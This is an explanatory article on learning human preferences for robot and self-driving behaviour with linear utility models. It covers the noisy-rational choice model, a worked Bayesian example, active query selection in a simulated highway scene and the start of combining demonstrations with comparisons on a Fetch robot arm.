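# Learning from human preferences about robot and autonomous-driving behaviour: linear utility models in practice

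## Utility as a weighted sum, and how comparisons reveal the weights

Preference-based reward learning is a technique in robotics for learning how people want a machine to move. Software shows a person two short movements, such as two ways of steering a car past a slower one, and the person picks the one they like better. From a series of such picks, a statistical procedure estimates a scoring rule that would account for them, and the robot or car then looks for the movement with the highest score. Researchers call the scoring rule a utility or a reward, or a cost when they flip the sign so that lower is better. For robot arms and self-driving cars, the rule has very often been linear, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of a few measurements of the movement.

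### Why engineers ask for comparisons

One way to tell a machine what counts as doing well is to write down a scoring rule. A programmer might give a car points for speed and deduct points for getting close to other cars, but it is hard to decide how many metres of extra gap make up for driving 5 km/h slower. Hardly anyone knows their own answer, though most people can recognise an overtaking manoeuvre that felt too tight. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, started from the difficulty people have in saying how much numerical reward an action or a whole movement should get. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, go further and hold that people cannot reliably attach a success value to a robot's movement at all. Giving a star rating is a milder version of the same task,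 and Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, judge that ratings put a higher mental load on people than comparisons do.

The main alternative to giving the machine numbers is to show it what to do. A person drives the car or steers the arm, and the software infers a utility under which that demonstration would have been a good choice. Roboticists call this inverse reinforcement learning. It works when people can produce the behaviour they want, but often they can't, because a robot arm has many joints to control at once and an aggressive driving manoeuvre is hard to perform on request. Bıyık (2022), in the Stanford dissertation *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds that people's habits and biases make their demonstrations differ from what they want, so even a skilled demonstrator may teach the wrong thing.

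Comparisons avoid these problems but provide less information. A demonstration contains an action for every moment of the movement, whereas the answer to "A or B?" only picks one of two options. The APReL paper gives the example of choosing between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down, where the choice carries at most one bit of information. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from preferences alone very inefficient for this reason, and combine preferences with demonstrations. Because each answer provides so little information, the utility should have few parameters to learn, which explains much about the form engineers chose for it.

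### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is one complete movement: the sequence of states and actions that a car or robot goes through from start to finish. In symbols it is $\xi = ((s_0,a_0),\dots,(s_T,a_T))$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (positions, speeds, where the other cars are) and $a_t$ is the action (steering, acceleration). A few seconds of driving can easily come to hundreds of numbers, and nobody has preferences about those one by one. So the engineer picks a handful of features. Each feature is a single number that software computes from the trajectory, such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car. Write $\phi_k(\xi)$ for the $k$-th of them. The linear utility of the trajectory is then

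$$U(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(\xi) = w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

Software can compute the features of any trajectory, so only the weights $w$ are unknown. A positive weight means that more of the feature is better, and a negative weight means that less is better.

The utility must be a weighted sum of the features, but this is less restrictive than it sounds because a feature can be any function of the trajectory. The simplest kind adds up a quantity at every time step, such as the distance from the lane centre. Bıyık and colleagues point out that, because the person judges whole trajectories, features can also treat some moments differently from others. For example, the smallest gap to another car depends on a single instant and can't be computed as a sum over time steps. If discomfort sets in sharply when the gap falls below ten metres, a feature can be defined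 to change sharply there too.

### From utilities to choices

Let $\psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$ be the difference between the feature lists of options A and B. If people always picked the option with the higher utility, choosing A would mean $w^\top\psi > 0$, which would rule out everything on one side of a plane in the space of possible weights. But people misclick, lose attention and waver over near-ties, and under this rule a single wrong answer would permanently rule out the true weights.

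The noisy-rational model softens the cut. It gives the probability that the person picks A as

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\beta U(A)}}{e^{\beta U(A)} + e^{\beta U(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A) - U(B))}}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. In between, choices are noisy when the options have similar utilities and nearly certain when one is much better. With more than two options, the denominator has one term for each. Stanford's online course book *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes the linear version as logistic regression on feature differences, which is a standard statistical method.

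The formula has several names because several fields arrived at it separately. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) traces it to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and it became known as the Bradley–Terry model. Roboticists often call it Boltzmann rationality. Statisticians still work on it, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory for very large numbers of objects and comparisons.

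Using an exponential rather than another rising curve can be justified by assuming that a person judges each option with a fresh random error and picks whichever seems best at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the logistic formula, as the Stanford book explains. Normally distributed errors give the probit model, whose curve is hard to tell apart from the logistic one.

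Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also derive the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by assuming that a person settles for good enough and falls short of the best option by $\epsilon$ on average. Many patterns of choice have that average shortfall. The noisy-rational pattern is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it assumes nothing further about how the person chooses, and its $\beta$ falls as $\epsilon$ rises. This is a good reason to start with the model when we know nothing about people's mistakes, but a weaker reason to keep it once we know more, because real mistakes may have a pattern.

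### One comparison, worked through

A car's trajectory can be described by three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher being better: progress along the road, gap to other cars, and lane keeping. Trajectory A gets ahead quickly and passes close to another car, while trajectory B hangs back. Suppose an engineer considers only two hypotheses about the passenger, who is either cautious, with weights (1, 2, 0.5), or hurried, with weights (2, 0.5, 0.5).

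| | Progress | Gap | Lane keeping | Utility if cautious | Utility if hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Trajectory B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.15 | 1.75 |

For the cautious passenger, the utility of A is 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.65, and the same sum for B is 2.15. B leads by 0.5, so with $\beta = 1$ the cautious passenger picks B with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 0.62. For the hurried passenger, A leads by 0.4, so the probability of picking B is 0.40.

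Now the passenger picks B. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the observed answer, and rescales so that the results add up to one. Starting from 50/50,

$$P(\text{cautious} \mid B) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.62}{0.5 \times 0.62 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.61.$$

One answer moved the odds from even to about three to two in favour of the cautious weights. Had the passenger picked A, the probability of those weights would have fallen to 0.39. The updated probabilities (the posterior) become the prior for the next question. The expected information gain in this example is only about 0.04 bits, far below the maximum of one bit, because both imagined passengers answer so unreliably. Still, ten different questions of the same strength, all answered in favour of caution, would raise the probability of the cautious weights to about 0.99.

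Lane keeping is 0.9 in both trajectories, so it adds the same amount to both utilities and cancels. The passenger's choice therefore gives no information about that weight, and changing it to 50 would leave the choice probability at 0.62. The Stanford book gives the information from one comparison as $p(1-p)\,\psi\psi^\top$, where $p$ is the choice probability and $\psi$ is the difference in features. Here $\psi = (0.3, -0.4, 0)$, so the row and column for lane keeping are all zeros. The answer gives information about the other two weights only through the combination $0.3w_1 - 0.4w_2$. A passenger with weights (3, 3.5, 0.5) would pick B with exactly the same probability as the cautious one, and telling them apart requires a question that mixes the features differently. This is why there is interest in active query selection, for which Sadigh and colleagues used a criterion called volume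 removal.

### Why the scale of the weights and β cannot come apart

Only the difference in utility enters the choice formula, so adding 100 to the utility of every trajectory changes nothing. Utility therefore has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, because doubling the cautious passenger's weights to (2, 4, 1) and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability the same. Comparisons can determine only the product $\beta w$. Identifying the rationality parameter therefore requires a calibration task where the utility is already known, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states.

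One common convention, used by Bıyık and colleagues, is to require the weights to lie within a ball of radius one and leave $\beta$ out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1. The length of the weight vector then takes the place of $\beta$, and a vector near the centre of the ball describes someone who answers almost at random. In the worked example $\psi$ has length 0.5, so under this convention no permitted weights can give a choice probability above 0.62, however careful the passenger is. An engineer who puts the features on a small scale is therefore assuming an unreliable user, perhaps without meaning to. The other common convention is to fix the length of $w$ at exactly one and keep $\beta$ as a separate parameter. The cautious passenger then has weights of about (0.44, 0.87, 0.22) and a $\beta$ of 2.29.

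The scale of the utilities doesn't affect which trajectory is best, because multiplying them all by a positive number preserves their order. It does strongly affect how fast the learner's probabilities change. In the worked example, a single choice of B raises the probability of the cautious hypothesis to 0.89 with $\beta = 5$, instead of 0.61, and only to 0.52 with $\beta = 0.2$. So if the passenger was the hurried one and tapped the wrong button, the learner with $\beta = 5$ gives odds of almost eight to one in favour of the wrong hypothesis.

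*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in small grid worlds where the utility was a linear function of the cells' colours, with 1,000 candidate settings. A simulated person first gave feedback on four known utilities, five times each, and the researchers fitted $\beta$ to that feedback. The person then gave five pieces of feedback on an unknown utility. Inference with the fitted $\beta$ did clearly better than inference with the default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy, and came close to inference with the true value.

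Guessing $\beta$ too high also hurt much more than guessing it too low. After a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true utility shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ grows. If the person never errs, the true utility remains a best-fitting explanation at any $\beta$. They therefore advise erring on the low side.

The calibration step is awkward because it requires a person to answer as though a stated utility were their own, and people may be more or less consistent when following someone else's rule than when consulting their own taste. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose it for simplicity over practicality, though they also found benefits from fitting $\beta$ in a study with real users.

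### Why the weighted sum

The choice model does not require a linear utility, and Bıyık's dissertation notes that the utility could in principle be anything up to a neural network. One practical reason to use a weighted sum is that it takes fewer questions to learn. With three features, it has three weights. Adding the squares and pairwise products of those features brings the total to nine, and even a small neural network has thousands. A person will answer perhaps a few dozen questions before getting bored. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020), which aims to avoid the linear assumption, acknowledges that highly structured models are inflexible and that less structured ones need tremendous amounts of data. In one driving simulation summarised in the Stanford book, the car moved erratically before any questions, followed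 its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

A linear utility also makes the posterior much easier to handle. A robot needs a measure of how uncertain its estimate of the weights is, if only to choose its next question, so it must keep a distribution over possible weights. With many parameters this becomes infeasible, and neural networks trained by ordinary gradient methods usually give a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. "APReL: A Library for Active Preference-based Reward Learning Algorithms" states in a footnote that it assumes linearity, as many others do, to keep the Bayesian computation tractable.

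When utility is linear, the logistic likelihood is log-concave in the weights, meaning that its logarithm curves downward everywhere. With a suitable prior, such as a uniform one over the ball, the posterior therefore has a single peak. It still has no simple formula, so software represents it by a set of sampled weight vectors, which it collects with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that spends more of its time where the posterior is high. To speed this up, Bıyık and colleagues replace the logistic curve with $\min(1, e^{w^\top\psi})$ when the person picked A, and reverse the sign of $\psi$ for B. Weights that agree with the answer all get a likelihood of 1, and the likelihood of the rest falls exponentially with the size of the disagreement. The replacement changes little in the worked example, giving 0.60 for the cautious passenger instead of 0.61.

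A person can also read the weights. For the cautious passenger, one unit of gap is worth two units of progress, and an engineer can check that against common sense before letting a car act on it. In one driving study in Bıyık's dissertation, the weights for speed and for avoiding collisions were very similar across users, while those for keeping to the lane centre and staying away from the road edge varied widely. In another, two users differed from the rest. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. A weight depends on the unit of its feature, so a larger number need not mean that people care more about that feature. Where two features nearly always rise and fall together, the answers give little information about how to divide the weight between them.

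A planner is software that searches for the best-scoring trajectory. Many planners for robot arms and cars already minimise a weighted sum of costs, using weights that an engineer has tuned by hand. Learned weights can replace these. Linear models are also used for other robots. *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots* (2024) describes a four-legged robot whose handshake has a reward linear in the handshake's parameters. The researchers learned the weights from pairwise choices, using the APReL library, to adjust the handshake to the user.

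### What the model takes for granted

All of this holds only if the features include whatever the person is reacting to. Suppose the passenger in the worked example picked B because A braked harshly near the end. Braking is not among the three features, so the Bayesian update attributes the choice to the features that did differ, and the learned weights imply that the passenger cares about the gap. More answers do not fix this, and if harsh braking tends to occur with small gaps in the trajectories shown, they increase the learner's confidence in the wrong weight.

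A weighted sum also assumes that each feature contributes in proportion to its value, regardless of the other features. An extra 0.1 of gap has the same value whether the car is nearly touching its neighbour or has the road to itself, and the same value at walking pace as at motorway speed. An engineer who foresees the problem can build a curve or a product into the features, as with discomfort below ten metres. The learning procedure cannot add one itself, because it only adjusts weights.

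Multiplying the probabilities of successive answers assumes that the same weights produced all of them. Bıyık's dissertation shows that when a user's preferences change with the situation, a learner looking for a single set of weights treats the changes as noise, and pooling answers from several people with different goals causes much the same problem. People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person whose own estimate of the utility converges on the true one, with a total error that grows more slowly than the number of choices. It combines this model with the noisy-rational formula because, with a fixed $\beta$, the formula describes a person's inability to choose perfectly but not their learning.

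The last assumption is that the choice depends only on the utilities of the options. The single number $\beta$ has to account for every other influence, such as how tired the person is, how hard the two videos are to tell apart, and which one came first. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on language models, relaxes this assumption by letting $\beta$ vary with the expected reliability of each answer. Some researchers add the same fixed chance of error to every question, which accounts for accidental answers. When there are three or more options, the formula also keeps the odds between A and B the same whatever else is on the list, even if the third option is a near copy of B. Neither change removes this property.

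## A simulated highway car that asks which manoeuvre is better

Bayes' rule determines what to conclude from an answer, but the two trajectories still have to be chosen, and if they are chosen carelessly the answer reveals little. Sadigh and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with a simulated car on a highway. Their software generates both trajectories for each question from scratch, searching for the pair whose answer will narrow down the weights the most. Other researchers have since reused the simulated road, the features and the learning procedure many times, and some of the best criticism of the method comes from experiments in the same driving scene.

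### The road, the other car and the features

The simulator shows the road from above. As Sadigh explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the dissertation that includes this work as a chapter, all vehicles obey the same simple equations. A car has a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\theta$ and a speed $v$, and its driver controls the steering $u_1$ and the acceleration $u_2$:

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = v\,u_1,\qquad \dot v = u_2 - \mu v.$$

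The dots stand for rates of change and $\mu$ is friction. The same steering input turns a fast car more quickly than a slow one, and a car that stops accelerating gradually loses speed. The model leaves out tyres and suspension, so the car cannot skid. The person judging the car's behaviour watches a screen and does not feel the braking, which limits the kinds of preference that can show up.

A second car shares the road. Both trajectories in a question start from the same state, and the second car does the same thing in both, so the options differ only in how the judged car drives. Five hand-written features describe the driving at each moment:

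| Feature | How the software computes it |
|---|---|
| Road edges | $c_1 e^{-c_2 d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the edge of the road |
| Lane centre | The same kind of curve, with $d$ as the distance to the middle of the lane |
| Speed | $(v - v_{\max})^2$, where $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit |
| Heading | How closely the car's heading agrees with the direction of the road |
| Other car | A stretched bell curve around the other car, longest in the direction that car is facing |

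Most of these are curves. Moving half a metre away from the road edge makes a large difference when the car is about to leave the road and almost none when it is in the middle. An engineer sets the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ by hand, and they determine where the effect drops off.

### What each answer does to the weights

The learning starts from a uniform prior over the ball of radius one and uses the simplified likelihood already described. With $I = +1$ if the person picked A and $I = -1$ if they picked B, each answer multiplies the probability of a weight vector $w$ by

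$$f(I\,w^\top\psi) = \min\left(1, e^{I\,w^\top\psi}\right),$$

This update keeps the posterior log-concave. The logarithm of $f$ is $\min(0, I\,w^\top\psi)$, which is zero for every weight vector that agrees with the answer and falls linearly across those that disagree. This function is concave, because a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Multiplying the probabilities of several answers adds their logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is concave. The uniform prior adds only a constant inside a convex ball, so the log posterior stays concave.

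The posterior therefore keeps a single peak, though the peak can be a flat region, even when the answers are inconsistent. If a passenger prefers A to B and later prefers B to A, the two updates multiply to $e^{-|w^\top\psi|}$, which is highest where $w^\top\psi = 0$. Together they favour weights under which the passenger is close to indifferent between the two, which seems sensible.

### Choosing a question by the volume it removes

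Suppose the software skips the rescaling step of Bayes' rule. The function $f$ is never larger than 1, so each answer can only shrink the total probability that is left over all weight vectors. Sadigh and colleagues call this total the volume, and they choose questions that remove as much of it as possible. Since nobody knows the answer in advance, a question's score is the volume that would disappear under the less helpful of the two answers. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate the search as

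$$\max_{x^0,\,u_R,\,u_A,\,u_B}\ \min\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[1 - f(w^\top\psi)\right],\ \mathbb{E}\left[1 - f(-w^\top\psi)\right]\right\}.$$

Here $x^0$ is the starting state, $u_R$ the actions of the other car, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ the actions of the judged car in the two options. The expectation is over the current distribution of weights.

In the earlier worked example, the passenger was equally likely to be cautious or hurried, and the utility difference $w^\top\psi$ was −0.5 for the cautious weights and 0.4 for the hurried ones. If the passenger picks A, the cautious hypothesis shrinks to $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$ of its size, which removes about 20% of the total volume. If the passenger picks B, the hurried hypothesis shrinks to $e^{-0.4} = 0.67$ of its size, which removes about 16%. The score is the smaller of the two, 0.16.

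If the options differ only in lane keeping, which both imagined passengers value equally, the question scores zero however large the difference is, because picking the car that keeps its lane better would remove nothing. But doubling all the feature differences in the original question raises its score to 0.28. The best questions are those on which the remaining hypotheses disagree by a wide margin.

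The software estimates the expectation by averaging over weight vectors sampled from the posterior, using an adaptive Metropolis algorithm that adjusts the size and direction of its steps. With the sample fixed, the score varies smoothly enough with the cars' actions to be maximised by a quasi-Newton method, a standard optimisation technique that follows slopes uphill. The search runs over starting states and actions, and the simulator works out the resulting trajectories, so the car can physically perform any pair the search finds. Searching over feature differences directly would be simpler, but many of them correspond to no pair of trajectories.

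The method has a mathematical guarantee. The volume removed has diminishing returns, since each question can only remove what earlier answers left. Functions with this property, called submodular functions, are known to suit greedy strategies, which take the best immediate step each time. For any small number $\epsilon$, the greedy method removes at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, if it asks $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions. To remove 90% as much volume as the best strategy, it needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions.

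This result compares the method with an ideal strategy but does not give the number of questions either needs. Bıyık and Sadigh, who build on the result, note that it ignores, among other things, errors from sampling the weights and the chance that the optimiser stops at a question that is only locally the best. The second omission mattered in their experiments. Volume removal itself also has a failure case, which later work on a home robot arm identified and tried to fix.

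### Tests with simulated drivers

Real people's true weights are unknown, so Sadigh began with a simulated user who answers every question using known weights. Sadigh measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, averaged over the posterior. Alignment starts at 0, when the learner knows nothing, and reaches 1 when the learned weights point in exactly the true direction.

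The full method beat two baselines, one without active selection and one that picked its questions from a fixed set instead of synthesising them. The paired $t$ statistics were 122 and 35 respectively, on 1,999 degrees of freedom. With that many measurements almost any difference is statistically significant, so the effect sizes are more informative. Dividing each statistic by the square root of the number of pairs gives average advantages of about 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations of the paired differences, so selecting questions actively helped much more than synthesising them did.

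After 200 questions, more than a passenger would answer, the distribution had settled close to the true weights, with a negative weight on nearness to the road edge, a positive weight on nearness to the lane centre and a strong preference for a straight heading.

A further test let the algorithms choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories to produce them. They did better overall, and active selection still helped, but synthesis lost its advantage over the fixed set. Sadigh's explanation is that a fixed set can cover a space of five feature differences quite well, and searching a list cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Synthesis is useful only because real questions must consist of real trajectories, and the space of those is far too large for a list to cover.

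### Ten questions to real people

The user study tested only whether people could use the method to arrive at a reasonable utility, and did not compare algorithms. The learner began with a reference distribution over the weights, which each participant personalised by answering ten questions. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate the trajectories that were best under their learned weights, a slightly altered version of those weights, and a heavily altered version. The heavily altered version was a basic check, while the slightly altered one tested whether the learned weights were at least better than similar weights.

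People preferred the driving that came from the learned weights. This is encouraging but does not prove much, because none of the three trajectories came from the reference distribution itself. A good starting point could have produced the same ratings even if the ten answers changed little. Sadigh also wrote that the study did not yet show that people could use the method to get a car that drives to their own taste. Most participants had ended up with very similar weights.

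### Up to three minutes for the next question

Synthesising a question is slow because each one requires a new Metropolis run and a new optimisation, and the person has to wait for both. Bıyık and Sadigh timed this on the driving task and on four others: landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a jointed body swim and tossing a ball towards baskets. The table gives the average seconds per question for this method and for the best of their faster ones.

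| Task | One question at a time | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Ball tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

At 79 seconds each, 150 driving questions would take 3.3 hours of waiting, whereas at 5.5 seconds they take about 14 minutes.

Choosing ten questions at once saves time. Before the session starts, the software draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and computes their feature differences. In each round it samples 1,000 weight vectors from the posterior, scores all the pairs against them and picks ten. The person answers all ten before the next update. The drawback is that the software cannot use the answers to the first nine questions in a batch when it chooses the tenth.

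The ten highest-scoring pairs are a poor choice because they tend to be near copies of each other, so answering one leaves almost nothing to learn from the rest. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore start from the 200 highest-scoring pairs and compare several ways of choosing ten varied ones. One method groups the 200 into ten clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central member of each, and a variant uses only pairs on the outer boundary. Successive elimination did best overall. It finds the two most similar remaining pairs, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

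Bıyık and Sadigh compared the methods on an artificial system whose features can take any combination of values. The method that asked one question at a time learned the most per question, and random selection the least. Successive elimination did significantly better than taking the top ten questions, and better than the plain clustering method, but its lead over the boundary variant was less certain. In the lunar lander and ball tosser tasks, however, one-at-a-time synthesis did poorly even per question. The researchers suspect that the optimiser kept stopping at locally best questions, a kind of error that the theoretical guarantee does not cover.

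The timings reflect more than batching, because the batch methods also pick from ready-made pairs while the slow method searches continuously. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this possible bias but argue that the slow method would stay slow with ready-made pairs, since it would still need a Metropolis run for every question. The guarantee for batches of $b$ questions requires $b\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions as the best strategy, because the proof uses the pessimistic assumption that only one question in each batch removes any volume. With batches of ten, that means 23 times as many questions to remove 90% as much volume. In the experiments, batching required far fewer extra questions than that.

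### Why the drivers came out alike

Because these questions were so quick to generate, Bıyık and Sadigh could ask ten people 150 questions each about driving and another 150 about the ball tosser. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a scenario where the speed was fixed and the planner only had to steer. The users' driving weights were again very close to each other, except for those of two users who were more tolerant of collisions. In the original study, the similarity could be explained by the shared starting distribution and the use of only ten questions, but that explanation is much weaker after 150 answers.

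The learning procedure is probably not to blame, because the same method with the same number of questions separated people into four groups on the ball tosser. Some aimed for the green basket and accepted the red one as second best, while three people wanted the red one. Others wanted green and preferred a ball thrown far away to one in the red basket, because a long throw at least looked like an attempt at green. The method can therefore detect differences between people when the features capture them.

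That leaves two explanations for the driving results. People may agree about how a car should behave on a nearly empty road, and Bıyık and Sadigh lean this way when they say that the task mainly captures natural driving. Alternatively, the features may be too coarse to reflect how people differ. Sadigh blamed the limits of the features and the simulator. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, point to the similar utilities in the original study and suggest that telling drivers apart may take more expressive features. Adding a learned feature improved their predictions for 14 of 15 people in the same driving scene.

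The formula for avoiding collisions suggests how this could happen. In Katz and colleagues' version of the scene, the feature at each moment is

$$-\exp\left[-\left(7\,\Delta x^2 + 3\,\Delta y^2\right)\right],$$

where $\Delta x$ is the sideways distance between the two cars and $\Delta y$ the distance along the road. Two cars in exactly the same place score −1. Lane centres are 0.17 apart, so a car driving right beside the other in the next lane scores −0.82. The feature adds up over time, which means that two moments of ordinary overtaking count as worse than one moment of complete overlap. A passenger who is relaxed about being alongside other cars but horrified by crashes has no weight with which to express this. If most people share that attitude, the learner will give all of them a similar compromise.

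There is also some evidence that people's preferences really differ. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) found, in a user study that asked linked series of comparisons, that people's weights for the lane centre and the road edges can vary widely. The design does not isolate the effect of the features, but the result makes it less likely that everyone wants a car to drive the same way.

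Sadigh also worked out what a planner can still rely on when the learned utility is wrong, either because the true utility isn't linear or because the designer left out a feature. In this setting, a car uses a learned utility to predict what a human driver will do. If every trajectory's learned score is within $\delta$ of its true score, the trajectory that is truly best for the driver has a learned score within $2\delta$ of the highest learned score. This is because its learned score can be at most $\delta$ below its true score, and the trajectory with the highest learned score can be overrated by at most $\delta$. A cautious planner can check that it stays safe against every trajectory in this $2\delta$ range.

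Comparisons can also be used to estimate $\delta$. If the learned utility puts B ahead of A by 0.3 and the person still picks A, the errors on the two trajectories must differ by more than 0.3. Sadigh gives a fast procedure for estimating the most likely distribution of errors from many such answers. It assumes that people answer without noise and that errors on different trajectories are independent. Independence is doubtful when the utility is missing a feature, which is the case that matters most here. Omitting harsh braking, for example, would shift the scores of all the hard-braking trajectories in the same direction.

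### Different weights, same driving

Alignment measures how close the learned weights are to the true ones, but a passenger experiences only how the car drives. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, argue that different weights can make a planner choose the same trajectory, so a learner may ask questions to distinguish weights that lead to the same behaviour. Alignment can also rank one learner above another whose weights make the car drive better.

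Both problems show up in the small worked example. Suppose that A and B are the only trajectories available. The true passenger is the cautious one, with weights (1, 2, 0.5) on progress, gap and lane keeping, for whom B is worth 2.15 and A only 1.65. One learner arrives at (1, 1, 5), which greatly exaggerates lane keeping. Another arrives at (1.5, 1, 0.5), which looks much more reasonable. Wilde and colleagues turn alignment into a weight error that runs from 0 to 1,

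$$\tfrac12\left(1 - \cos\angle(w, w_{\text{true}})\right),$$

and by this measure the first learner has an error of 0.27 and the second only 0.06. But the first learner picks B, which is what the passenger wants, and the second picks A, which gives the passenger 23% less utility than B would. Wilde and colleagues' alternative, the path error, measures this loss. It takes the trajectory that the learned weights recommend, scores it with the user's true weights, and reports how far it falls short of the best one.

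In the simulated highway scene, the weight error and the path error were computed for each of 3,000 random weight vectors. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors fell into a few clumps, even though the car can steer and accelerate by any amount. Large regions of the weight space therefore produce practically the same driving.

Each candidate question pairs two weight vectors, $w^P$ and $w^Q$, with the trajectories P and Q that are best under them. The regret of P is how much worse P is than Q for a person whose true weights are $w^Q$, and the regret of Q is the reverse. The software adds the two regrets, multiplies the sum by the probability of each weight vector given the answers so far, and asks about the pair with the highest result. Both weight vectors in that pair are still plausible, and mistaking one for the other would lead to much worse driving for that person.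 Two weight vectors that lead to identical driving have no regret, so the software doesn't ask about them.

Wilde and colleagues compared this with a method that picks questions by information gain about the weights. They ran each experiment 200 times, with ten questions per run, using simulated users who answered according to the noisy-rational model. The learner used a cruder model, in which people pick the better option 85% of the time no matter how close the options are.

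On the ordinary driving task, the information-gain method ended with more accurate weights, but both methods produced about equally good driving. With further features, such as sideways acceleration and the smallest gap to the other car, the information-gain method made little progress after the sixth question. Its median path error was still about 0.05 at the end, while three quarters of the regret runs had errors very close to zero by the eighth question. The gap was widest for a mobile robot with 19 weights, navigating a building with areas that users had marked as good or bad to drive through. With regret questions, nearly every run found the right route after five answers, although both methods estimated the robot's weights equally badly.

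The regret questions were also easier for the simulated users. In the driving task, a user following the noisy-rational model would pick the truly better option with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 under information gain, because the regret method favours trajectories that differ a lot in cost and are easier to tell apart. The method also has an advantage for real people, since each option is the best driving for some set of preferences. Katz and colleagues describe an information-gain question from the same scene, without that restriction, in which people had to choose between a car that repeatedly hits its neighbour and one that leaves the road and reverses. They too switched to showing trajectories that are optimal for some set of weights, because they wanted to learn from realistic driving.

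Wilde and colleagues' best argument for judging learners by behaviour comes from a test in new situations. They created 40 simulated users, with 200 imperfect estimates of each user's weights, and computed the path error and weight error of each estimate in the scene used for learning. They then moved the other car to five different starting positions and measured the path error again. Path error in the original scene had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new scenes, compared with 0.28 for weight error. With the extra features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. The test somewhat favours path error because path error is also the outcome being predicted, but that outcome is also what a passenger would care about. Weights that were almost exactly right gave perfect driving everywhere, while moderately wrong weights sometimes led to good driving and sometimes to bad.

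Path error has its own weakness, because it is a ratio and utilities have no natural zero. If an engineer adds 1 to the lane-keeping feature of every trajectory in the worked example, no preference changes, but the cautious passenger's utilities become 2.15 and 2.65, and the loss from picking A drops from 23% to 19%. The figures are therefore comparable only if everyone defines the features the same way. All the evidence also comes from simulated users whose weights Wilde and colleagues drew at random, and some of these users would have preferred not to follow the road. Real people's weights probably vary much less, judging by the two driving studies in which they came out alike, and these experiments did not test whether regret questions help with people like that.

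For the mobile robot, neither error in one task predicted how well the robot would do in another. Each feature except travel time described a single area of the building, so a person's answers about one route revealed little about areas far from that route.

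## A home robot arm and questions people can answer

People find a robot arm hard to steer, and they can compare two of its movements only if they can see the difference. Two 2019 Stanford studies addressed these problems on the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one seven-jointed arm. One combined a clumsy demonstration with comparisons, and the other changed how the software chooses its questions.

### A demonstration first, then comparisons

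Palan and colleagues gave the Fetch a reaching task. The arm has to bring its gripper as close as possible to a goal without hitting a nearby block, and stay low to avoid knocking things over. Three features describe each trajectory: the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to the block.

Comparisons alone are slow to find the right region of the weight space, but they are good at fine distinctions once that region is small. Even an imperfect demonstration narrows the region at once. The researchers' method, DemPref, therefore starts with demonstrations and treats them as noisily rational, just like answers. If $\Phi(\xi)$ is the feature list of a demonstrated trajectory, its probability is taken to be proportional to $e^{\beta^D w^\top\Phi(\xi)}$, where $\beta^D$ is a separate rationality parameter for demonstrations. Starting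 from a uniform prior over the ball of radius one, the distribution after $n$ demonstrations is

$$P(w \mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D \sum_{i=1}^n w^\top\Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

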